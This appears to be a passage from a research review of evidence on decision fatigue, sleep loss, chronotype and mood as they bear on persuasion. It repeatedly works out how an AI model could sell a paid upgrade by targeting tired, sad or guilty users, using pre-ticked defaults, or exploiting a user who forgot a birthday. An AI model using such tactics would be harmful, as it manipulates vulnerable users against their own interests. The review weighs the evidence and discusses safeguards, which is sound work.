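A Swedish study dealt with the differences between patients much better. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) used records of 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses on Sweden's medical advice line. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". One of the researchers, Emil Persson, had earlier reported that orthopaedic surgeons scheduled fewer patients for operations as their shift went on, so the team had no obvious reason to want evidence against decision fatigue.

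They first explored a pilot set of 203,100 earlier judgments to find good ways of testing the idea. They then preregistered their hypotheses, analyses and rules for excluding data, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new calls.

A pattern that looked like decision fatigue appeared in both the pilot data and the new data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues doubted that this was because tired nurses stop asking questions and play safe by sending people to hospital, since different patients call at different hours, partly because local clinics close.

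Suppose, for example, that at any time of day nurses give the top rating to half of the callers with chest pain and a tenth of everyone else. If callers with chest pain make up 12% of calls in the morning and 23% in the evening, the share of top ratings will rise from about 15% to about 19%, even though the nurses judge cases the same way.

The researchers therefore compared tired and fresh nurses during the part of the afternoon when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. During this overlap, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about four. Calls reached both groups from the same queue in an essentially random order. Both shifts also drew on the same staff, so the comparison was not between two different kinds of nurse.

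The second comparison was between calls before and after a break. The researchers picked out stretches in which a nurse handled at least five calls in quick succession, stopped taking calls for 8 to 40 minutes, and then handled at least five more. The mix of callers should change little in so short a time. But the records show only gaps between calls, so nurses may have spent some of these "breaks" on paperwork.

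In both comparisons, the team tested whether tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating for that type of complaint, relying on habit instead of gathering more information. They also tested whether tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings on average, as the safe choice. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

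| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Effect of fatigue | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in shift or just started | Nurse's usual rating | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Late in shift or just started | Urgency | 9,648 | *d* = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before or after a break | Nurse's usual rating | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before or after a break | Urgency | 3,794 | *d* = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

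The effects were tiny late in the shift, and before breaks they were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. All four Bayes factors in favour of no effect were above 22, and the team had set 10 as the threshold for conclusive evidence.

The Bayes factors overstate the evidence for no effect, because the alternative hypothesis allowed for effects far larger than anyone expects. The clearest example is the urgency ratings late in the shift, where the factor is 22 in favour of no effect even though the interval only just includes zero. A rough recalculation that assumes mostly effects below 0.4 under the alternative gives a factor of about 1.4 in favour of an effect, which is practically neutral.

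The intervals are more informative because they allow for a small effect on urgency but make a *d* much above 0.1 unlikely after most of a working day. The longer laboratory task of Dang, Xiao and colleagues had an effect about three times that size, but on people's ability to hold back a key press. Either fatigue impairs that kind of control more than it impairs medical judgment, or nurses have ways of coping that laboratory participants lack.

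Andersson and colleagues did not ask the nurses how tired they felt. The nurses also had software to guide them through each call, which may have reduced the effects of fatigue. The main comparison took place in the afternoon, so it cannot show how lack of sleep affects judgment at 1 a.m.

### From professionals to users

If the nurses' upper limit of about 0.1 applied to the paid upgrade, waiting until the user was tired would raise the share who buy it from 10% to at most about 12%. But unlike users looking at an offer, the nurses weren't being sold anything, and nobody was systematically trying to persuade them to choose a particular rating. They also had training, guidelines and responsibility for a patient to keep them careful. A user alone at night has none of these and might be more affected. However, a tired user can close the app, while a nurse has to answer the next call.

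Decision fatigue also predicts that people will choose the default, which may be to refuse. The parole judges refused more requests as the session went on, and the army doctors gave less sick leave later in the day. The main example in the other direction is antibiotics, which patients often want and GPs prescribed slightly more often later on. But patients also ask for opioids, and those prescriptions did not rise. In the 1998 experiment, too, depleted people favoured inaction. So even if decision fatigue is real, it gives an assistant little reason to save an ordinary offer for 1 a.m.

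The prediction changes if the seller makes buying the default, for example with a box that is already ticked. Danziger and colleagues cite field experiments on German car buyers, who chose features one after another and accepted the manufacturer's default more often later in the sequence. Meier and colleagues mention a similar finding that voters were more likely to choose the status quo the more ballot questions they had already decided. Car buyers and voters are closer to an assistant's user than nurses or judges are, because they were making their own choices. The hypothesis therefore predicts that an assistant would sell more upgrades by putting the offer at the end of a long series of settings, with "yes" already selected, than by making a plain offer late at night.

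A company could check its own sales records for a time-of-day effect, and those records would at least involve real offers. But people who use an assistant at 1 a.m. may differ from those who use it at 10 a.m., and they may want different things from it. A higher rate of sales at night would therefore be no better evidence of fatigue than the nurses' urgent calls at midnight. Anyone auditing chat logs faces the same problem.

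## Persuasion experiments on tired people and at different hours

Experiments can measure persuasion directly, unlike the field records of judges, doctors and nurses. Researchers choose at random who will be tired, give everyone the same message and measure how much it persuades them. Some experiments tire people with a few minutes of mental effort, some keep them awake, and others compare morning with evening.

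### Weak and strong arguments

Resisting a message you disagree with takes effort, because you have to think of objections. If self-control weakens with use, people who have just exerted it should think of fewer. Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, gave participants either a task that depleted self-control or an easier one, then a message in favour of a policy they opposed. The depleted participants resisted less, but mainly when the arguments were specious. Strong arguments persuaded both groups about equally.

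The elaboration likelihood model predicts that when people examine arguments less carefully, bad arguments become more persuasive and good ones become less persuasive. Here, bad arguments did become more persuasive, but good ones did not become less so.

Burkley (2008), in *The role of self-control in resistance to persuasion*, found nearly the opposite. Across four studies, resisting a message made people do worse on a later self-control task, and depleting their self-control beforehand made them easier to persuade, particularly with strong arguments. Burkley argues that strong arguments are the ones that take effort to resist.

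Both results could be right if "weak" and "strong" meant different things in the two laboratories. Tiredness can only matter for arguments of middling strength, whose flaws take some work to find, because everyone rejects a hopeless argument and accepts an overwhelming one. The specious arguments in one laboratory and the strong ones in the other may both have fallen in that middle range. Testing this would require an experiment with several grades of argument instead of two. If this explanation is right, tiredness would most increase a user's chance of accepting an upgrade with a plausible case that a rested user would see through, and would make little difference with a real bargain or an obvious rip-off.

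Depletion may also affect what people buy without changing how much they like it. Wan, Rucker and colleagues, in *The Effect of Regulatory Depletion on Attitude Certainty* (2010), asked 54 students in Hong Kong to write down their thoughts for six minutes. Half had to avoid thinking about a white bear, which takes constant self-control, and the rest could think about anything. All the students were told that their opinion was extremely important, then spent 30 seconds on an advertisement that made strong claims for a new snack. The two groups liked the snack about equally, but the depleted students were more certain of their opinion (*d* of about 0.8). Wan and colleagues think these students felt they had worked hard and concluded that they had considered the advertisement thoroughly.

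At the end, the students could buy a pack for about a dollar. Among the 45 who liked the snack, 83% of the depleted students bought one, compared with 55% of the others. That gap of 28 percentage points has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

### Persuasion without action

Most of this research measures what people say they think. Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood, in *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* (2018), also recorded what people did. In each of their three studies, the depleted students had up to six minutes to copy a paragraph in English, their second language, typing with their weaker hand and leaving out every space and every letter "e". The other students copied a paragraph in Hebrew, their first language, without these rules. Both groups then received a message that combined strong arguments with an emotional or expert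 presentation, and finally made a seemingly unrelated choice.

In the table, a positive *d* means that the depleted students' attitudes were closer to the message than the other students' attitudes were.

| People | Message | Attitude (*d*) | Behaviour, depleted students | Behaviour, other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | Video in favour of a vegan diet | 0.45 | 48% chose a free meal at a vegan restaurant | 52% |
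| 104, half of whom saw the message | Film about being kind to others | 0.66 | Gave 2.86 shekels | 4.83 shekels |
| 137 | Dietitian's article on the dangers of sugar | 0.49 | 33% chose a sugar-free drink | 42% |

In all three studies, the depleted students agreed with the message more but did not act on it more often. In the donation study, the researchers had paid each student 15 shekels, about $4, and an on-screen message invited them to give some of it to graduate students who could not afford to run their own research. The depleted students acted on this message less than the other students did.

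The donation study is also the only one of the three that included people who saw no persuasive message. They watched a film of beautiful places instead, so comparing the groups shows what the film about kindness changed. Among the students who were not depleted, those who saw the kindness film gave about twice as much (4.83 shekels against 2.35), but their stated attitudes towards helping others were no warmer. Among the depleted students, attitudes were much warmer after the kindness film (8.14 against 6.88 on a nine-point scale), but donations were practically identical, at just under three shekels. If the study had measured only attitudes, the film would have seemed to work only on the depleted students.

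Itzchakov and colleagues explain the gap by habit. A depleted person accepts the message but then does what they usually do, because doing something new takes effort. In the sugar study, depleted students chose drinks they rated as more habitual (*d* = 0.40). Among students who picked a sugary drink, habit strength predicted how much they drank only if they were depleted. The researchers did not measure habit for the donations, and assumed that people normally keep what they earn. They conclude that a depleted customer who has been talked into a new brand of coffee or a new phone would probably not buy it.

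Their data don't fully support that conclusion. With about 49 people in each group, the comparison of restaurants has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so depletion could have raised the share who chose vegan food by as much as 16 points. The three studies together are more informative. On a common scale and weighted by precision, their effects on behaviour average about −0.25, with an interval from roughly −0.5 to zero. A large increase in compliance is therefore unlikely, at least for requests like these.

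Between 2008 and 2010, Loes Janssen, Bob Fennis, Kathleen Vohs and others published experiments in which depleted people agreed more often to requests, for instance to give to charity. The experiments tested techniques that lead up to the final request in steps, such as the foot-in-the-door, which starts with a small favour and moves on to a larger one. Fennis and Janssen argued that the early steps themselves use up self-control and so make people more likely to agree to the last one. The large replications of ego depletion make this doubtful.

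Itzchakov and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the conflicting results. In the earlier experiments, a live person made the request and applied considerable pressure, whereas the students in their own study read it on a screen and could ignore it without offending anyone. An AI assistant falls between the two, because its offer is text on a screen but it can reply to a refusal, and some users would feel rude cutting it off.

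Janssen and Fennis later showed that depletion can also make people harder to persuade. In the four experiments of *Mindless resistance to persuasion* (2017), people with low self-control were less likely to comply with a request and had a less favourable attitude to an advertised product when the situation contained a cue that encouraged resistance. They seem to have followed the cue instead of thinking about the offer, as they would have followed a cue in its favour. A user who has learned to distrust offers from chatbots might therefore refuse more reliably at 1 a.m. than at 10 a.m.

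Even when depletion makes people easier to persuade, the effect may not last. In a University of Twente student thesis, *Are you in for the long run?*, Boom (2009) found that depletion raised both agreement and compliance, but that the effect shrank once participants had recovered. This fading matters less for a subscription, which continues until the user remembers to cancel it.

The large preregistered replications of ego depletion give a reason to doubt these effects on persuasion, but they don't settle whether the effects are real, because they measured performance on puzzles and attention tasks. Brief depletion tasks had an average effect of about 0.07 in those replications, while the effects on attitudes in the studies by Itzchakov and colleagues were six to nine times as large. If the true effect on persuasion were also 0.07, an experiment with 98 people would detect it only about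 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would find an effect if there were none.

The typing task may have been more draining than the ones in the replications. Students who did it rated themselves 0.8 to 1.6 standard deviations more depleted. But the rating combined how difficult, effortful and tiring the task was, and typing without the letter "e" is difficult. In the replication by Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, people also found the hard task far more effortful than the easy one, but it left them only slightly more tired. The large effects on persuasion are more likely to be chance results that got published, though a preregistered experiment with a few thousand people could show otherwise.

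### A night without sleep

Keeping people awake affects them much more than a typing exercise does. For *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues recruited 88 students at Michigan State University and repeatedly warned them not to press the Escape key, because this could destroy valuable data. About a week after their first session, the students returned at 10 p.m. Half slept for eight hours in the laboratory's bedrooms, and half stayed awake all night while staff watched them. In the morning, the researchers gave every student a written account of their time in the study, which falsely claimed that they had pressed the Escape key in the first session. The researchers asked the students to confirm the account by typing their names underneath, and asked again if they refused.

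At the first request, 50% of the sleep-deprived students signed, compared with 18% of the rested ones. After the second request, the totals were 68% and 39%. The odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times as high without sleep (interval 1.7 to 11.8), which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8. Nearly all of the difference appeared at the first request. Among those who refused then, 36% of the sleep-deprived and 25% of the rested signed at the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

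In the first session, the students had also answered three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Sleep loss had the largest effect on the students who fell for these puzzles most often. Students who rated their sleepiness at one of the top two points on a seven-point scale had odds of signing 4.5 times those of everyone else. Mood did not predict signing, although the sleepless night had dulled both good and bad feelings.

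It is unclear how many of the students who signed believed the accusation, because they did not know what signing would lead to and nobody asked them to describe what they had supposedly done. A student who had been up all night probably wanted to go to bed, and signing was the quickest way to finish.

If a purchase worked like that signature, an effect of this size would raise the share of users who buy the upgrade from 10% to about a third. But most people who are up at 1 a.m. have not missed a night's sleep. Krizan and Curran (2024) explain in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* that two processes control sleepiness. Pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake, and only sleep relieves it. The body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours, reducing sleepiness in the early evening and increasing it in the early morning hours.

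Someone who got up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 14 hours at 9 p.m., but their body clock is still keeping them alert. By 1 a.m. they have been awake for 18 hours, and their body clock is doing less to keep them alert. The students in the false-confession experiment had stayed up all night and been awake for roughly 24 hours. Krizan and Curran add that people cope fairly well with mild fatigue if they can choose how to deal with a task. Unlike most laboratory participants, a user at home can leave a decision until the morning.

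Krizan, Curran and the law professor Richard Leo have since proposed benchmarks to help judges decide how far to trust a sleep-deprived suspect's statements. According to Neuroscience News' *Exhaustion Loophole*, the lowest level begins at 24 hours without sleep, or two consecutive nights of only four hours' sleep. An ordinary late evening falls well short of that. The benchmarks rest on limited evidence. In 2024, eight years after the Michigan experiment, Krizan and Curran still called the experimental evidence on false confessions preliminary and wrote that nobody had yet established how tired a person must be before the risk of a false admission rises.

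In *Sleep and interrogation*, Krizan, Miller and Meissner (2021) tested a more common amount of sleep loss. They asked about half of their participants to go to bed two hours later than usual and get up two hours earlier for two nights. Wrist monitors showed that this group slept 4.6 hours a night on average, compared with 6.9 for the others. Everyone then ticked the offences they had committed on a list of 20, which ranged from carrying fireworks to drunk driving, and described the worst one to an interviewer. The researchers recruited 143 people and could analyse data from 118.

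The tired participants admitted to much the same offences as the rested ones, but gave the interviewer 7% fewer of the details an investigator would want, such as who, where and when (*d* = 0.32). That difference is uncertain, because the researchers had not preregistered their analysis and the confidence interval they report includes zero. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that two short nights make people more forthcoming. It differed from the Michigan study in more than the amount of sleep, because the interviewer made no accusation and asked for a story, which takes more work than giving the signature the Michigan study asked for.

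Sleep loss may have a clearer effect on memory. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, gave people misleading information about something they had seen and then tested what they remembered. Young adults who had missed a night's sleep were more likely to include the false details in their answers, as were young adults and teenagers who had spent a week with only five hours a night to sleep. A tired user might be similarly easy to mislead about what they had agreed to earlier in a long conversation.

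*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* is closer to everyday use of an assistant. Participants estimated a quantity, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. Rested people moved about 34% of the way towards the advice, and people who had been awake all night moved about 43%. The increase was largest when the advice was of medium quality. Some of it may have been sensible, because people who know they are exhausted have good reason to rely less on their own judgment, although they would be wrong to rely on an adviser who had something to sell.

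Sleep loss can also make people less willing to help others. *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping* reports this pattern in individuals, in groups and across whole societies. The laboratory part included only 24 adults, testing each of them both rested and short of sleep. If tired people simply agreed to requests more often, they should also have agreed to help more often.

Pressure may explain some of the difference. In *The effect of sleep on public good contributions and punishment*, players decided how much of their money to put into a shared pot. Players who were short of sleep contributed about as much as rested ones when nobody could fine them for keeping their money, but more than rested ones when other players could. The result depended partly on how the researchers measured sleep loss, but it fits the evidence that depleted people gave in to a live requester and ignored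 a request on a screen.

### Morning people and evening people

The effect of the hour depends on chronotype, a person's tendency to be at their best in the morning or in the evening. Researchers call the extremes larks and owls. May, Hasher and Healey (2023) describe a synchrony effect, in which people often perform best when the hour suits their chronotype. A lark should therefore be worse at weighing an offer in the evening, and an owl in the morning.

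In Martin and Martin's (2013) *Morningness-eveningness orientation and attitude change*, 220 people who did not oppose voluntary euthanasia read either strong or weak arguments against it, at 9 a.m. or 7 p.m. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones when people read them at their best time of day (morning for morning types, evening for evening types), but argument quality made no reliable difference at the wrong time. People also thought more about the message at their best time, which accounted for the greater attitude change.

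Martin and Martin predicted that people would be more persuaded at the time of day when they are most alert, which is the reverse of the usual worry about late-night selling. Their prediction fits the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that an upgrade backed by good arguments sells better to an alert user.

The effect of time of day on persuasion seems to depend on age. Most people over 60 handle demanding tasks better in the morning. Yoon, Lee and Danziger (2007), in *The effects of optimal time of day on persuasion processes*, found that older adults were influenced more by the strength of the arguments in the morning and more by the relevance of the accompanying picture in the afternoon. Younger adults relied mainly on the arguments at both times, even though morning was their worse time. If this holds for AI assistants, knowing the time of day would be useful for persuading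 a retired user but of little use with a student.

People's suspicion of sales tactics also varies with the time of day. Marketing researchers who ran three studies reported in 2014 that both morning people and evening people were more alert to manipulation at their own best time of day. Evening people were also more suspicious overall. An assistant that saved its offers for 1 a.m. would therefore reach a disproportionate number of evening people, who may be its most sceptical customers.

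The largest effect of chronotype comes from a study of confessions. In *Midnight Confessions*, Scherr, Miller and Kassin (2014) asked 60 students, all clearly morning or evening types, whether they had ever done any of 20 illegal or unethical things. Each "no" brought 32 repetitive questions that took about seven minutes to answer, so denying everything would have taken well over two hours. Each "yes" raised the chance of having to meet a police officer at a later date. The students had to choose between immediate boredom and a worse consequence later.

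Owls admitted to an average of 13.7 things at 7:30 a.m. and 9.4 at 7:30 p.m., a difference of more than one standard deviation. Larks admitted to more in the evening (10.4) than in the morning (8.3), but that difference could have been due to chance. Time of day made no significant difference for the students as a whole. Both types also admitted to slightly more in the second half of the interview than in the first, which Scherr and colleagues attributed to fatigue.

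Nobody knows how many of the admissions were true, so the owls may have been more compliant in the morning or just more honest. The morning group was also very small. Judging by the averages, it had only about 19 of the 60 students, about ten of them owls. The researchers had assigned the sessions at random, so such a large imbalance suggests that some students never turned up at 7:30 a.m. The owls who came may have been unusual in other ways.

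Despite its title, the study did not test anyone at midnight. The university's ethics board would not allow sessions earlier in the morning or later at night, and the evening session in the euthanasia experiment began even earlier, at 7 p.m. Most people's body clocks still keep them alert at these hours. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who have stayed up until 1 a.m., when even evening types may be less alert.

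### Which requests gain from tiredness

The table compares how the quality of the arguments mattered in the experiments that measured agreement or advice-taking.

| Study | State | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and colleagues | Depleted | Specious arguments gained, strong ones hardly changed |
| Burkley | Depleted | Strong arguments gained most |
| Itzchakov and colleagues | Depleted | Strong arguments gained, with no weak ones for comparison |
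| Wan and colleagues | Depleted | Strong arguments did not clearly gain, but people were more certain of their opinion |
| *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* | Awake all night | Advice of medium quality gained most |
| Martin and Martin | Wrong time of day | Strong arguments did no better than weak ones |
| Yoon and colleagues | Older adults in the afternoon | Pictures mattered more and arguments less |

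When people were tired or tested at a bad time of day, strong arguments became more persuasive in some of these experiments, were unaffected in others, and lost their advantage over weaker arguments in the rest. Poor and middling arguments were affected more consistently, generally becoming more persuasive or at least losing their disadvantage. Timing is therefore most useful to a seller whose offer the user would reject after careful thought, which is also when the user has most to lose.

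The results differ just as much by outcome. Depleted people often reported more favourable attitudes, and those who liked the snack also bought it more often. But in the studies of restaurants, donations and drinks, depleted people acted on the message no more often than the others. Sleep-deprived students were much more likely than rested ones to sign a false statement, but they had been awake all night.

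Effort may explain much of this. If tired people take the easiest option, as the decision fatigue hypothesis holds, they should agree when agreeing is easier than refusing. Signing a false statement was easier than disputing it, and a night owl questioned at 7:30 in the morning could escape seven minutes of questions by admitting to something. Giving a detailed account of a crime was harder than giving a vague one, and keeping one's money was easier than putting some of it in an envelope. The snack result fits less well, because buying the snack took more effort than not buying it, although the effort was small and the students already liked the snack. The explanation also came after the results, so it needs its own test.

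Such a test could offer the same upgrade to tired and rested users in two ways. In one version, a single tap would dismiss the offer. In the other, the assistant would reply to each refusal with a new reason to buy, so the user would have to keep arguing or give in. If the effort of refusing is what matters, tired users should buy no more than rested ones in the first version and clearly more in the second.

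## Persuasion experiments on mood

A user whose job application keeps going wrong is probably discouraged as well as tired. Experiments on mood mostly suggest that discouragement makes people harder to persuade. In several of them, people in a mildly bad mood judged messages more carefully than happy people, who were more likely to accept weak arguments and believe lies. But some specific feelings, including sadness, guilt and sudden relief, have made people more willing to pay or to comply.

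A mood is a diffuse good or bad feeling that isn't directed at the decision at hand, while an emotion such as guilt is briefer and has a clear cause. Much of the research concerns mild, everyday happy and sad moods, according to *Affective Ingredients*, a handbook chapter on how feelings alter thinking.

### How researchers change people's moods

Researchers usually influence mood by showing people a film, asking them to write about a happy or sad event in their own lives, or playing them music. They often present the persuasive message as part of a separate study, so that participants don't connect the two. They then ask participants for their opinions on what the message proposed, and sometimes ask them to list the thoughts they had while reading. Many experiments also compare strong arguments with weak ones, to see how carefully people read the message.

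Films can change moods a great deal. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, showed 111 students a 12-minute clip from either the sad film *Steel Magnolias* or the nature documentary *Blue Planet*. Those who saw the sad film later rated their sadness at 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 0.5 for the others (*d* = 2.8). Some may have reported the sadness they thought the film was meant to cause. Even so, if an experiment with such films found no effect of mood, a weak treatment would be a less likely explanation than in the large replications of ego depletion, which barely tired their participants.

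### What a mood might do to judgment

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in the 1980s that people use their mood as information. When people judge something, they check how they feel about it and can mistake an existing mood for a reaction to it. In their best-known experiment, Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People said they were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer mentioned the weather first, presumably because this reminded them why they felt as they did.

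Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless later examined survey answers from more than a million Americans. Most kinds of weather were unrelated to how satisfied people were with their lives, and the few effects they found were tiny. This makes the best-known evidence for the theory weaker than it once looked. The theory could still be right, because they did not repeat the telephone experiment and weather may have little effect on mood.

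Schwarz and others added that people use their mood to judge how much care a situation needs. A bad mood suggests that something is wrong and prompts close attention, while a good mood suggests that all is well. Diane Mackie and Leila Worth also expected happy people to think less carefully, but because a good mood fills the mind with pleasant thoughts and leaves less room for the message. They found that happy people could tell strong arguments from weak ones if they could read them for as long as they liked.

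Duane Wegener, Richard Petty and Stephen Smith argued that happy people protect their mood rather than being careless. They avoid thinking about depressing messages and read uplifting ones closely. Sad people have less reason to be selective, because almost anything they do might cheer them up. Other researchers have since found that sad people sometimes prefer to think about uplifting messages too, which makes this contrast less clear.

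Persuasion may also depend on whether the message matches the person's mood. Sad people tend to think sad events are more likely, so they should find a warning about a sad outcome more convincing. These accounts lead to different predictions about the paid upgrade.

| Account | Discouraged user | Happy user |
|---|---|---|
| People mistake their mood for a reaction to the offer | Likes the offer less | Likes the offer more |
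| Mood indicates how much care is needed | Checks the arguments | Relies on first impressions |
| A good mood takes up attention | No particular effect | Misses flaws unless there is plenty of time |
| People protect a good mood | Reads cheerful and gloomy offers alike | Reads a cheerful offer closely and avoids a gloomy one |
| The message matches the mood | Responds to "don't lose another draft" | Responds to "write even better drafts" |

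Only the last of these gives an assistant a clear reason to target discouraged users over others, and only if it words the offer as a warning.

Herbert Bless and colleagues tested how carefully people think in different moods in two experiments with 162 female students, reported in *Mood and persuasion*. The students received a message arguing for something they opposed. Sad students were persuaded only if the arguments were strong. Happy students found strong and weak arguments equally persuasive, unless the researchers told them to pay attention to the content. This exception suggests that the happy students could judge the arguments but didn't bother to, which is hard to explain if a good mood uses up the attention that judging them requires.

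In the second experiment, the students had to do another task while they received the message. Strong arguments then no longer persuaded the sad students more than weak ones did. The distraction made no difference to the happy students, presumably because they weren't checking the arguments anyway. If tiredness works like distraction, a discouraged user who is also tired late at night would lose the protection that a low mood provides. They might be inclined to check the offer but unable to concentrate on it. However, Bless and colleagues did not test tired people, who can't stop being tired the way a distracted person can stop the other task.

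The experiments were also small for what they tested. Each had about 80 students, divided by mood, argument strength and instruction or distraction, so each combination may have contained only about ten people. Ebersole and colleagues found only a weak version of the similar effect for people who enjoy thinking, and the mood effect would probably also shrink in a preregistered study as large as theirs.

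### Sad sceptics and happy believers

Joseph Forgas, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, has made the strongest case that a bad mood protects people. In *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?*, he reviews his experiments on whether people believe doubtful claims, absorb misleading information, accept what others tell them, spot lies and see meaning in nonsense. In all of these, a good mood made people more gullible and a bad mood made them less so.

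In *On being happy and gullible* (2008), Forgas and Rebekah East put participants in a good, neutral or bad mood and showed them interviews with people who denied committing a theft, some truthfully and some falsely. Participants in a bad mood were more sceptical and better at detecting the liars. But catching more lies does not prove better judgment, because someone who doubted everybody would catch every liar and also reject every honest denial. Communication researchers similarly found, in a study of 208 people, that happy interviewers were less likely than sad ones to detect deception, whether by a friend or a stranger.

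*The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* starts from the finding that people detect lies better when they concentrate on what a speaker says instead of how the speaker looks and behaves. Sad people should do better because they pay more attention to the content. This proposed explanation might not apply to chatbots, because a text conversation has no face or posture to distract a happy user. But a friendly tone or confident wording could still sway that user, so the advantage of a low mood might shrink rather than disappear.

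Forgas describes a bad mood as helpful in situations that require close attention, which a simple offer at a clear price may not. His later chapter, *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, extends the argument to trust and again concentrates on mild moods. His conclusions rely heavily on his own group's experiments, so large replications by other laboratories are especially important.

If Forgas is right, an assistant trying to sell a poor upgrade would be more likely to succeed if it waited until the user was happy, for instance when they reported that they had an interview. A safeguard that blocked offers only when users seemed low would not stop such an offer.

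### Sadness and willingness to pay

People can doubt a product's claims and still want the product. In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), Lerner, Small and Loewenstein reported that sadness makes people willing to give up more money for an object. They showed each of 199 students a sad clip from *The Champ*, a disgusting one from *Trainspotting* or part of a nature documentary. Some students were then given a set of highlighters and said how much they would sell it for. Others chose between the set and various sums of cash, which showed how much money they would forgo to get it.

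People usually demand more to part with something than they would give up to acquire it, which is called the endowment effect. Disgust lowered the value students put on a set of highlighters both when selling and when buying, and the gap vanished. Sadness lowered the price at which students would sell but raised the amount they would pay, which reversed the gap. Because these two unpleasant emotions had opposite effects on what students would pay, a system that detected only that a user felt bad could not determine whether to make an offer.

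The result also contradicts the idea that people mistake a bad mood for dislike of whatever they are considering. Cynthia Cryder and colleagues proposed instead that sadness makes people focus on themselves and on loss, and want to replace what is missing. In their experiment, sad people focused more on themselves, which accounted for much of the link between sadness and the price they offered.

Garg and colleagues repeated the price experiment with new films and an insulated water bottle. The students filled in a form with 28 choices between the bottle and sums from $0.50 to $14, knowing that they would receive what they had chosen at a price fixed beforehand. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 on average and the others at $5.35, a difference of 20% (*d* = 0.40). Half of the students were also offered buttered popcorn and a drink during the film, in case a treat satisfied the wish for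 something new, but this made no difference.

The replication succeeded only narrowly, with a *p*-value of 0.04. The researchers, who included Lerner, a co-author of the original study, had set the sample size by the time available and did not mention preregistering the study. They combined the two experiments into an estimate of 0.43 (interval 0.12 to 0.77) and called for larger replications, ideally in many laboratories. The students were also choosing between a bottle and money they had not yet received, which is easier than paying with their own money.

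If the combined estimate applied to the paid upgrade, the share of users who buy would rise from 10% to about 20%, with an interval of 12% to 30%. Even 20% is probably too high for an ordinary bad evening, because the sad film raised sadness by 2.8 standard deviations. If the effect on price grew in proportion to sadness, it would be about 0.14 for a user one standard deviation sadder than usual, which would raise the share to about 13%.

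If discouragement made users want a product more, the effect would be hard to notice in a conversation because the assistant would not have to mislead anyone. A discouraged user could understand the upgrade being offered, doubt half of what the assistant said about it, and still want it more than they would have in the morning.

### Guilt

The evidence that guilt increases compliance is more extensive. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) combined 47 effects and found an average correlation of 0.26 between guilt and agreeing to a request. That is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.54, which would raise the share of users who buy the upgrade from 10% to about 23%. None of the many experimental features tested made the effect reliably larger or smaller.

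They also calculated a correlation of 0.35 after correcting for imprecise measurement of guilt and the limited range of possible responses. These corrections estimate what a perfect experiment would have found, so the uncorrected figure is a better guide to what an assistant could achieve. Even that figure may be too high, because it leaves out failed experiments that nobody published.

Boster and colleagues studied people who already felt guilty when someone asked them for something. An assistant could exploit such guilt by, for example, immediately offering a paid gift service to a user who mentions having forgotten a daughter's birthday. A guilt appeal, by contrast, is a message meant to cause guilt, and it can also make people angry. The result for existing guilt therefore does not directly apply to the companion apps that plead with users to stay.

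### Relief after fear

The experiment on Polish drivers, who found an advertisement where they expected a parking ticket, used a technique called fear-then-relief. In *Two for the seesaw*, Dolinski (2011) reviews his experiments on the technique and compares it to the "good cop, bad cop" routine, in which a suspect who has held out against a brutal interrogator confesses to a kind one.

Relief after fear can make people more likely to agree to a request, but fear by itself does not. In one experiment, high school students expected to take part in a study of learning with electric shocks. Some then heard that they would be throwing darts instead. While the students waited, a young woman asked them to help with a charity event for an orphanage. The relieved students agreed more often than students who had expected darts from the start, whereas those still expecting shocks agreed less often.

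Dolinski proposes that fear starts a program of action, such as freezing or running away. When the danger suddenly disappears, that program stops before another has taken over, and for a moment people respond out of habit, which usually means agreeing to a polite request. To test this, his team had a man grab shoppers by the shoulder as they left a mall. The shoppers turned round in alarm and saw that he was blind. Shortly afterwards, someone else asked them to spend five minutes on a questionnaire. When the man had only apologised, 53% agreed, compared with 30% of shoppers who had never met him. When he had also asked how long it was until a certain hour, which made them look at their watches and do a sum, 30% agreed.

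An on-screen prompt to work out what an upgrade would cost over a year might have the same effect as the sum, which makes it a possible safeguard. The 23-percentage-point gap is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.6.

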